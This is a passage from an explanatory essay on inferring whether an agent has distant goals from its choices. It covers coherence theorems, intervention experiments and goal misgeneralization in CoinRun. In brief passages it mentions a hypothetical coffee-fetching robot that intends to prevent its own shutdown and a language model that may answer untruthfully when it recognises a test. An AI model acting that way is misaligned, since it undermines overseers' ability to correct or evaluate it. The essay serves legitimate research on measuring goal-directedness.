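A second contradiction may mean that U must assign f(B) the same value as a third final state, and so on. If the chain of equalities reaches every final state, U is constant. Loops like the cookie cycle also force equalities, even though the agent never reverses its choice between any two foods, so they must count as contradictions in the theorem.

Conversely, suppose the equalities leave two or more separate groups of final states. For any two groups, either the agent consistently favours one or it never has to choose between them. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because any groups in a cycle would already have been merged. So numbering the groups in order of preference gives a non-constant utility function for which the policy is optimal.

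Wentworth and Lorell's first example is an agent that can reach any state at any time but always stays where it is. Every state would have to be at least as good as every other, so only a constant utility function fits. In this sense, always staying put is as incoherent as going round in circles. The theorem does not rely on the trader imagined in older arguments for coherence, who sells an agent one exchange after another, for a small fee each time, until its money is gone.

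### Counting the policies that pass

A small example shows how strong the test is. An agent takes one step among three states and can reach any of the three from any starting state. A deterministic policy picks a next state for each starting state, so there are 3³ = 27 policies. The last column gives the MEG score toward the final state when each starting state is equally likely.

| Number of different states the policy chooses | Policies | Ties broken freely | Ties broken at random | MEG (nats) |
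|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | Only a constant ranking fits | Fails | 0 |
| Two | 18 | Passes | Fails | 0.46 |
| One | 3 | Passes | Passes | 1.10 |

With free tie-breaking, 21 of the 27 policies never choose at least one of the states, so they fit the goal "anything but that state". The other 6 choose a different state from each start and fit only a goal that ranks all states equally. An agent following an arbitrary fixed rule would pass 78% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that the agent has a goal rather than an arbitrary rule by a factor of 1.3 at most. With random tie-breaking, 24 of the 27 policies fail, and a pass can raise those odds by a factor of up to 9.

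But the stricter rule rejects too many policies. If the same world has a second step, the agent can still reach every final state whatever it does first. All its first moves are therefore equally good, and the rule requires it to choose among them at random. None of the 729 deterministic two-step policies passes, not even those that go to the same final state every time.

Free tie-breaking has the opposite weakness, which gets worse as the world grows. With ten states, each reachable from each, a one-step policy fails only if it chooses all ten, and about 0.04% of policies do. The observer can do much better by offering two outcomes at a time. For ten outcomes that takes 45 choices, one for each pair, and about 96% of arbitrary patterns then fit only a constant ranking, even with free tie-breaking. (For three outcomes it is 2 patterns in 8.)

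An agent can pass the test under either rule without having a distant goal. If it ends up with the cookie from every starting point, it may want to have a cookie at the deadline, but it may also like the taste or have a habit of reaching for cookies.

### Refuting distant goals before the end

In Wentworth and Lorell's proof, the policy is followed to a final state, but an observer often has to stop watching long before then. If an agent chooses A over B in one October situation and B over A in another, this shows only that V(A) = V(B), meaning that the best outcomes still reachable from each are equally good. If the agent can undo everything in November, all the October states have equal value, and no October choice can refute the hypothesis that the agent has a distant goal. Early choices are informative when they limit the outcomes the agent can reach later.

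If the near variables N from the d-separation theorem screen off F, and the observer treats the agent's later decisions as part of the environment, then any winter goal gives each near state a single expected utility. Suppose a mouse in October exchanges cheese for seeds, seeds for nuts and nuts for cheese, depending on which food it starts with. These choices can all be optimal for a winter goal only if that goal gives the three foods the same expected utility. The observer can therefore rule out, in October, every winter goal that gives them different expected utilities.

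This holds even if chance affects what happens between October and January, and the observer does not have to know how well each food keeps. The mouse may also be wrong about this, as long as its beliefs are the same whichever food it starts with, because such beliefs cannot produce a cycle. False beliefs can still lead MEG to the wrong goal, as with the mouse that thought cheese would last the winter.

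### When no two paths meet

The test works only if the agent can reach the same choice by different routes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of the theorem that it is trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths form a tree, branching but never rejoining. Every path is then the best way to reach its end state. We can even rationalise a whole policy on a tree by taking one point off each end state's score for every departure from the policy needed to reach it. Following the policy is then strictly best at every branch. Wentworth agreed that Byrnes's point was technically correct.

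A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies this to language models. If the state is the text so far and each move adds a piece of text to the end, there is only one way to arrive at any given text, so every language model is coherent. The commenter found this unsatisfying. To get a meaningful result, the observer has to define the outcome more coarsely, for example as whether a program works, so that many texts lead to the same outcome.

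Recording history in the state has the same effect. In another commenter's example, an agent goes to Prize Room A if it enters by the front door and to Prize Room B if it enters by the side door, though it can reach both rooms from either door. These choices contradict each other if only the room counts, but not if the state includes the door, because "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are then different outcomes.

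Every choice may leave such a record in the physical world. Byrnes notes that, given the laws of physics and unlimited computing power, someone could restate a preference for never using one's little finger as an absurdly complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He regards this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, different histories do lead to the same state. A person who cares about what a history ledger shows in 2050 could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would call the preference one about the path taken rather than about the distant future. Wentworth adds that real agents cannot observe the microscopic state, so the theorem does not describe them at that level.

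A third commenter argued that any short-sighted maximiser can be recast as a long-term one unless we consider only some interesting set of resources. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs a notion of space and time, but not of resources. The commenter then claimed more broadly that everything optimises something at a distance under some description of outcomes. This is right if the description of the final state can be detailed enough to preserve the agent's whole history. But if an observer specifies the suspected outcome beforehand, such as enough food in January, the description no longer distinguishes between most of the agent's possible histories, and the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function does not apply.

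### Rewards along the way, uncertainty and mistakes

The theorem sets every reward before the final time to zero. If rewards can fall anywhere, some short-term utility fits any behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell say that the result extends to goals with a few rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any. They compare this to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be placed freely, but only certain forms in regions without charges. An observer who suspects a goal with a reward every spring can still test the choices made between one spring and the next.

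Chance events are a fairly small complication if the agent still sees the current state. Each move then leads to one of several possible next states, and the equation uses expected values. Uncertainty about the current state is a bigger problem because the proof assigns one value to each state, while an agent that can't see the state acts on its beliefs about it. For example, a mouse that can't see inside two burrows may choose the left one after smelling nuts there and the right one on a windy day, even though the contents of each burrow are the same both times. Its choices are contradictory if judged by the true state, though they were reasonable given what it knew. Wentworth and Lorell say that this kind of uncertainty breaks the proof completely. It also gives the agent reasons to store information in its surroundings, and the observer would have to infer the agent's beliefs as well as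 its values.

They sketch a version for agents that make mistakes. If each choice can be up to ε worse than the best option, opposite choices between A and B show only that their values differ by at most ε. These allowances add up around a cycle, so any two foods in the cookie cycle may differ by 2ε, and any two outcomes in a cycle of a hundred by 99ε. If the best food is worth 1 more than the worst, the agent must lose at least 0.5 in at least one exchange in the cookie cycle. With the same gap in the longer cycle, no single loss need be more than about 0.01. Short cycles are therefore much stronger evidence against a distant goal than long ones.

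### Caring about the outcome and about conduct

Byrnes has a different objection, which is that Wentworth frames coherence as if an agent must either coherently pursue a distant goal or be as uninteresting as a rock. His counterexample is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act always with honour and integrity. Byrnes adds that people find some things pleasant or unpleasant right now, and that they learn what to value from a flawed and incomplete picture of the world.

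Suppose Bob can clear his debt by working overtime in one situation, and only by cheating a friend in another. He clears it in the first and stays in debt in the second. He could have chosen either outcome both times, so his choices imply contradictory preferences about the debt. Under the theorem, the only utility function that fits both choices is one that is indifferent to the debt. But Bob does care about his debt. The test refutes the hypothesis that the debt is all he cares about, but doesn't show that he has no goal about it.

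MEG handles Bob better. If an honest way to pay comes up 80% of the time, he clears the debt in 80% of cases and scores 0.19 nats per decision for the goal of being out of debt, the same score as the mouse that finds the cheese on 80% of mornings. The observer could instead remove the contradiction by adding "cheated a friend" to the list of outcomes. But each addition puts more of the agent's history into the final state, and with enough of them no behaviour could fail the test.

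Many people have distant goals but also scruples about how they reach them, so an observer should expect real agents to fail the exact test. A failure is most informative when the agent has no reason to care which route it takes, as in the exchanges of food.

### Measuring coherence in small artificial worlds

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, replace the yes-or-no test with a ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting a given policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking an optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting that policy by picking one at random. Every policy in their setting is optimal for some reward function, because rewards can be attached to any move, but the ratio is high for policies that are optimal for many reward functions.

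Computing the ratio directly is hard, so they trained classifiers to tell the two sources apart. If both sources are equally common and a classifier gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 has a coherence of 4.

The researchers generated 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states, four actions, no chance events and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. In half the worlds they rewarded a random selection of moves and computed the optimal policy, and in the other half they chose the policy at random. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without using the rewards. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever, then the number of onward moves available from the states it visited, then how long it took to settle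 into a loop. Policies computed from rewards stayed put less often and visited states with more onward moves. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did hardly better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

These results show that optimising a reward has detectable effects on behaviour, but they reveal little about how far ahead the agent looks. Policies for sparse rewards, which fall on only a few moves, should depend more on planning ahead than policies for rewards on every move. Xu, Ngo and Soto trained classifiers to separate these two kinds of policy, but the classifiers failed. The researchers suggest that the two kinds were nearly the same in such small worlds. In worlds with less regular structure, even optimal policies looked almost like random ones.

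A follow-up post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, reported success in larger game environments, including on policies unlike those in the training data. However, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call the results on new policies inconclusive. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones in a taxi game with 500 states, and a classifier could tell the two groups apart. They also changed 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its choices fitted no distant goal in Wentworth's sense. The classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, perhaps because a contradiction can involve only a few states while the classifiers respond to a policy's overall pattern. An observer looking for contradictions would do better to check the equation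 itself, state by state.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to doing that, but with language models' stated preferences instead of their actions. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might lead to the good ending with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. If a model values the starts only for what they lead to, and rates the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0, it should rate the starts at 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers used each model's choices between pairs to estimate its utilities for all four situations, then measured how far these were from the best-fitting values derived from the endings alone.

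The gap shrank substantially as models became more capable. It stayed large when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so flexible fitting alone doesn't explain the result. This is fairly good evidence that the larger models' ratings of situations reflect where those situations usually lead. However, a model could give the same ratings without pursuing any of the outcomes if it had learned from its training text that people rate promising situations highly.

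## Breaking the link between near and distant outcomes

A mouse that passes every coherence test may still care only about the cheese. The near and distant goals predict different moves only if the cheese's effect on the winter outcome changes. The observer therefore changes how the near variables N affect the distant outcome F, makes sure the agent knows about the change, and checks whether it still pursues N within the observation window. The observer does not have to wait until January, because the mouse responds to what it expects to happen then.

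### Cutting the link and reversing it

The observer can break the link by filling the burrow with seeds, so that the mouse will have enough food in January with or without the cheese. A mouse that wants only winter food then has no reason to go to the cheese or to avoid it. In the model of MacDermott and colleagues, it would choose at random, though a real mouse might carry on as before.

Reversing the link gives a clearer result. Suppose stored cheese now attracts thieves, so having cheese lowers the chance of enough winter food from 0.7 to 0.3. The winter mouse then has a reason to avoid the cheese.

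The table compares a mouse that wants cheese with an equally skilled mouse that wants winter food. The last column is for an observer who sees the mouse go to the cheese on 16 of 20 mornings.

| Link from cheese to winter | Cheese mouse goes to the cheese | Winter mouse goes to the cheese | Odds in favour of the cheese goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| Cut | 80% | 50% | 47 to 1 |
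| Reversed | 80% | 20% | about 17 million to 1 |

These odds hold only if the winter mouse has understood the change. Twenty mornings of observation should not make anyone 17 million times more confident, because doubts about what the mouse believes will limit the evidence long before that point.

### Responding to a changed mechanism

*Discovering Agents* contains a formal version of the experiment. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for every ordinary variable in the causal graph, which determines how the ordinary one depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of N determines how the mouse's move and the side the cheese is on affect whether the mouse gets it. The mechanism of F determines how the cheese affects the winter, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second while the experimenter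 holds all the others fixed.

The best move for the mouse on ice depends on the probability that it lands on the side it chose and the probability that the cheese is on the right. It should go right if both are above 0.5 or both are below, and left if only one is above. Moving either probability across 0.5 changes the policy, so both mechanisms have arrows into the policy.

To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter makes everything directly downstream of a variable ignore it. The arrow from that variable's mechanism to the policy is "terminal" if two conditions hold. First, the policy still responds to changes in how the variable comes about, even though the variable no longer affects anything. Second, the policy stops responding if the agent's decision no longer affects anything, which shows that the agent was adapting in order to bring something about.

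Applied to the autumn mouse, the tests give these results:

| What the mouse wants | Adapts when different moves lead to the cheese | Still does so after the cheese stops affecting the winter | Adapts when the cheese's effect on the winter reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winter food only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it cares enough about the winter |
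| Neither (it just turns toward the stronger smell) | No | No | No |

The last row shows the habit that could not be distinguished from a goal over twenty ordinary mornings. The third column also avoids the problem with ties. After the cut, a winter mouse may keep going to the cheese because nothing else is better, but it has no reason to adjust if the floor starts carrying it to the opposite side.

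Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions. One is that the agent chooses the best policy after every change and breaks ties in a fixed order, so that it never changes its policy without a reason. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption is especially hard to meet for a distant goal, because the agent has to know about every change. Learning from repeated trials is too slow when the outcome is in January, because each trial takes a year. The observer would have to give the mouse a sign instead, such as spoiled cheese in its store, and hope that it draws the right conclusion.

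The results also depend on which variables the observer includes. If the graph omits what the agent really wants, the procedure labels the direct causes of the omitted variable as the goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the graph contains the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct, the procedure labels a correct reading as the designer's goal. If the observer leaves out the reading, the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal. Similarly, if the graph stops at N, the winter mouse will appear to want cheese for its own sake. If the graph stops at F, the observer cannot tell whether the mouse wants winter food for its own sake or to live until spring.

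A thermostat cannot learn, so it will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training. Retraining such a policy with the link cut would reveal what the training process selects for. But to learn about the finished policy, an observer has to make the change detectable in the policy's observations.

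### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another way to break the link is to guarantee the distant outcome whatever the agent does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other policy just as good for it. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still set it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

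Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ the alternative. The main condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y set to the values it would have under π]

Y is the outcome, or a set of outcomes if the agent needs several to make its policy worthwhile. Y contains no unnecessary outcomes, and the definition fixes Y only in the circumstances where this is necessary. An agent therefore does not intend an outcome in circumstances where that outcome would have occurred anyway.

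Suppose the mouse can go to the cheese or stay at home. With the numbers from the first section, going gives the winter mouse an expected utility of 0.7 and staying gives it 0.3. If it would get the cheese even by staying, staying is also worth 0.7. The same is true if it would get the winter food that going would have brought, so it intends to get both the cheese and the winter food. For a mouse that cares only about cheese, going is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. Guaranteed cheese raises the value of staying to 1, but guaranteed winter food leaves it at 0, so this mouse intends to get only the cheese.

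Both mice intend to get the cheese, because the definition covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues welcome this, since they want to capture instrumental goals. Their coffee-fetching robot, for example, intends to acquire the beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off. But free cheese would keep both mice at home, so the observer has to guarantee F to learn anything about the distant goal.

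The definition has a strange result for a mouse that wants both cheese and winter food. Guaranteed winter food doesn't keep the mouse at home, because it would miss the cheese, but free cheese does, because the cheese also brings its usual winter benefit. Adding winter food to the guarantee is then unnecessary, so the mouse counts as intending only the cheese, although it also wants the winter food. If an agent continues after the observer guarantees F, then F was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, but it may still have been part of the reason.

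Ward and colleagues also prove a graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Conversely, in any graph with such a path, some choice of probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. The winter mouse has the path D → N → F → U. The cheese mouse has D → N → U, with F on a side branch, so it cannot intend F. An observer who doesn't know where the utility node belongs can conclude from the criterion only that if the mouse believes its moves have no effect on January, it intends nothing about January.

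When the agent's utility is unknown, they offer a behavioural version, under which the agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter guarantees that outcome. The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. The second condition settles ties, so a winter mouse whose January food is secure must stay at home, even though going to the cheese would be just as good.

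Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user's opening message already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the message mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded. The demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a reply had changed in a meaningful way.

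### What stopping and continuing are worth

As an invented example, suppose that after the observer cuts the link, an agent that wants F stops pursuing N with probability 0.7, and an agent that wants N stops with probability 0.1, perhaps because something distracts it. If the agent stops, the odds that it wants F rise by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1). If it continues, the odds that it wants N rise by a factor of 3 (0.9/0.3). An observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely should therefore assign the distant goal a probability of 0.875 if the agent stops and 0.25 if it continues.

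Now suppose that the agent notices the change only half the time, and that an agent which hasn't noticed stops with probability 0.1 whatever it wants. The agent that wants F then stops with probability

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

The other agent still stops with probability 0.1. Stopping now favours F by 4 to 1, and continuing favours N by only 1.5 to 1 (0.9/0.6).

The observer is really weighing four hypotheses, each of which combines a goal with a belief. If all four start at 0.25, they end up as follows:

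| Hypothesis | Probability after the agent stops | Probability after the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants F and noticed the change | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wants F and did not notice | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wants N and noticed the change | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wants N and did not notice | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the agent continues, we can nearly rule out the first hypothesis but cannot tell the other three apart. An agent that wants F and thinks the old link still holds behaves exactly like one that wants N.

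Repeating the experiment may not help much. If the agent has a fresh chance to notice the change on each of ten mornings and continues every time, the evidence favours N by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. But if the agent either notices at the outset or never does, half of the agents that want F would go on behaving like agents that want N, and no number of mornings could favour N by more than 2 to 1. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − a), where a is the probability of noticing. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the limit from 2 to 10, so the observer may gain more by making the change obvious than by watching for longer.

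The observer can also test the belief separately, using a choice that depends on the belief but not on the goal being tested. Suppose the belief is that damp spoils cheese. Both mice may want to keep a piece of cheese fresh until tomorrow, so if the mouse moves it out of a damp corner, the mouse has probably learned that damp spoils cheese. The observer can ask a language model what it believes, although a model that recognises the test may not answer truthfully.

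Stopping can also mislead, because the 7 to 1 figure holds only if the intervention does not change the appeal of the near goal. If damp also gives the fresh cheese an unpleasant smell, half the mice that want cheese for its own sake might stop, and stopping would then favour F by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. The observer can measure the effect of the smell by exposing a second group of mice to it while keeping their stored cheese dry, provided that these mice know their stored cheese will last.

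One of the GPT-4 demonstrations went wrong in a similar way. Ward and colleagues asked the model to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under the behavioural definition, the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4, because it changed its policy when the user already knew how.

Ward and colleagues consider two interpretations that fit the same change in behaviour. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned it, in which case the intervention changed its beliefs and it had not intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the explicit mention made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. In that case the intervention changed its goals, and it may have had that intention at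 first.

### Beliefs that fit everything the agent has seen

An agent can notice the change, reason perfectly and still not respond as the observer expects. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an agent's past behaviour determines its choices in a new situation. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in its familiar environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, but two models can fit all of this and still predict different effects from the same intervention.

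In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and blood pressure affects how well they work. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. A second drug then puts every patient in that range. The AI can predict how the 40% will respond to each treatment, but the data don't determine how the other 60% would respond if a drug put them in that range.

With treatment 1, 40% of all patients are in the range and do well. Once everybody takes the second drug, the success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. With treatment 0, 20% are in the range and do well and another 20% are in the range and do badly, so its success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, the AI could prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 succeeds with probability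 0.8 and treatment 0 with 0.2. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with 0.8.

The observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent sees nothing else before deciding, the observer can rule out d* when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(success and z) > P_d*(success and z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

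Here z is the value that the intervention will impose, and the subscript shows which decision the agent takes. The last two terms are the probability that z would not have occurred naturally. The more often z occurs naturally, the easier the condition is to meet.

We can apply this to a mouse that wants winter food and chooses between cheese and seeds. Suppose that in damp winters cheese leaves it with enough food 10% of the time, and seeds 90%. The observer plans to pour water into the burrow and expects the mouse to switch to seeds. If a fraction w of past winters were damp, the condition becomes 0.9w > 0.1w + 1 − w, which holds only if w is above 5/9. If 20% of winters were damp, the chance of success after the flood, under the mouse's model, could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.82 for cheese and from 0.18 to 0.98 for seeds.

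A winter mouse might therefore keep collecting cheese even though it wants food in January and knows that its burrow is wet. It may believe that rainy autumns ruin stored cheese, rather than the damp itself, and so not expect a bucket of water to do any harm. That belief fits everything the mouse has experienced. If cheese did better than seeds in dry winters, it makes sense for the mouse to continue, but an observer would mistake it for a mouse that likes cheese.

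More information can narrow the range of possible models. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments where experimenters have already intervened on some of the variables. Knowing that certain variables have no hidden common cause also helps. For the mouse, this might mean knowing that anything that affects the damp affects the food only through the damp. But if the agent learns only that a variable has changed in some way, such as that this winter will be different, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

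Relaxing the assumptions makes the bounds looser. In the medical example, the AI's estimate of how much better treatment 1 is than treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If its probabilities for the familiar environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard measure of distance between distributions), the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88.

The bounds also assume that the observer can see the agent's actual utility, which isn't possible for a suspected distant goal because F lies beyond the observation window. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has replaced the measured version of a patient's health with its own. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range is −1 to 1, which excludes nothing. If the AI counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. The observer therefore needs some independent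 knowledge of how the measured outcome relates to the suspected goal.

These results limit what an observer can predict from past behaviour, which is a good reason to carry out the intervention instead of trying to work out its result. The agent's response is new evidence, but the observer still has to interpret it. The example of the flooded mouse shows that a wrong guess about the agent's model can be as misleading as a wrong guess about whether the agent noticed the intervention.

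### Coins, walls and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents had learned a goal that could not be identified from their behaviour in training. They trained the agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. In training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" explained their success equally well.

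The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Both outcomes occur within the same short game, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent looks far ahead. But it follows the same logic as the mouse experiment, because in both, two outcomes had always occurred together until someone changed the environment.

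Moving right is ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates the value of each situation, gave its highest values just before the agent passed through the wall, so an observer who inferred the goal from these values would have been wrong.

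An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* compares trained agents with a baseline agent. The baseline got the coin in 55.5% of levels where its position was random, and the standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which might just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59% could have looked like evidence that the agent was seeking coins. A newer training method, which let the agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins without any reward information, raised the rate to 71.7%.

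The agent's training history also matters. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level went on to collect them anywhere. An observer can therefore use the training history to identify outcomes that always coincided, and separate those first.

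Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition of intent to both kinds of agent. When the experimenters place a coin directly in front of the agent from the original training, it keeps running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent with more varied training takes the coin and no longer heads for the end, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

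Here too, an agent's beliefs make its goals harder to infer. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on coins in one position might not recognise a coin elsewhere. They found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's values at any stage of a level, as we would expect whether the system failed to recognise the coin or did not value it.

They have a stronger case for ruling out a general loss of skill. In a small gridworld, they used the method of Orseau and colleagues to compare goal-directed descriptions with mechanical ones. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that kept heading for the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and moved at random everywhere else. If an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent like the second policy's when the link changes, the observer learns little about which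 goal it had.

Another of their games is closer to the case of cheese and winter. The agent collects keys, each of which can open one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Keys correspond to N and opened chests to F. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The researchers then reversed the proportions, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

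## Estimating how much weight the agent gives to later outcomes

Changing how cheese affects the winter can show that a mouse cares about January, but not how much. The mouse might want a full store in January and still prefer a crumb today. Researchers usually express this trade-off with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.35 of its value, and one a hundred steps away for about 0.00003. How short-sighted a given γ is depends on the length of a step, since 0.9 per day is short-sighted for an animal preparing for winter, but 0.9 per year is not.

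In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes that the agent chooses whatever brings the most discounted reward, perhaps with some mistakes, and searches for rewards that would make the observed choices best. Most methods fix the discount factor in advance. If the observer doesn't know it, different combinations of rewards and discount factor can explain the same behaviour. For example, a mouse that crosses a wide field to reach a store of nuts may be patient, or it may be impatient but value nuts very highly.

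### One unit now or two units later

Suppose a mouse can take 1 unit of food now or wait for 2 units, and that 2 units are worth exactly twice as much to it as 1. If it waits five steps for the larger portion, then

2γ^5 > 1, so γ > 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.871

If the same mouse refuses to wait ten steps, then

2γ^10 < 1, so γ < 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933

Two choices have narrowed the discount factor to a small range, but the calculation depends on knowing how much each portion is worth. If the larger portion were worth ten times as much as the smaller one, waiting five steps would show only that γ is above 0.631.

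It also assumes that waiting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Suppose the waiting place is warm, and each step there is worth 1.1 units to the mouse. Even a mouse that gives no weight to later outcomes (γ = 0) would then wait, as a patient mouse would, because 1.1 units of warmth now are worth more to it than 1 unit of food now.

Smaller rewards for waiting can explain both choices. If each step of waiting is worth 0.49 and γ is 0.5, the total value is 1.01 for waiting five steps and 0.98 for waiting ten, so the mouse accepts the short wait and refuses the long one. For any discount factor between 0 and 0.933, some constant reward per step of waiting (possibly zero) fits both choices. The lower limit of 0.871 came entirely from assuming that this reward was zero.

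Further choices can separate these explanations:

| Choice offered | γ = 0.9, waiting worth 0 | γ = 0.5, waiting worth 0.49 per step | γ = 0, waiting worth 1.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit now, or 2 after five steps | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 1 unit now, or 2 after ten steps | Takes 1 | Takes 1 | Waits |
| 1 unit now, or five steps of waiting and no food | Takes 1 | Takes 1 | Waits |
| Five steps of waiting either way, with 1 unit at the start or 2 at the end | Takes 2 | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |

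The last test is the best one because the mouse spends the same time in the warm place whatever it chooses. The value of waiting therefore cancels out, and only the food and its timing affect its choice.

### What varied environments reveal

The same problem arises with any number of states and actions. Cao and colleagues showed that observing one policy leaves one number per state undetermined, so many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A second environment, where the agent's actions have different effects or the discount factor is different, helps because the reward must also fit the agent's behaviour there. The paper also shows that two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing", which means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in both.

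Most pairs of settings should meet the condition if the actions have varied enough effects. With ten states and five actions, an adjustment that works in both settings has to satisfy 50 equations with only 20 unknowns. But if the two settings are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards. If no reward function fits both policies, the observer can conclude that one of the assumptions is wrong.

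Sometimes one environment is enough, if the agent faces a known deadline and its rewards don't change over time. As the deadline approaches, less of the future remains to influence the agent, so changes in its behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its possible paths through them are varied enough. The observer must also know the terminal reward, which is what the final state is worth to the agent. This might be zero if the agent is playing a game that ends while the observer is watching. But if the observer stops watching the mouse in October, the terminal reward includes whatever the mouse expects its store to be worth in January, which is what the observer wanted to find.

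Restricting rewards to depend only on the state, not the action, helps in some environments but not all. Suppose a mouse always spends the day somewhere in its burrow and the night somewhere in a field, and its discount factor is 0.9 per half-day. Adding 0.9 to the reward for every place in the burrow and subtracting 1 from the reward for every place in the field would change none of its choices, so observing the mouse could not reveal which reward function was the true one.

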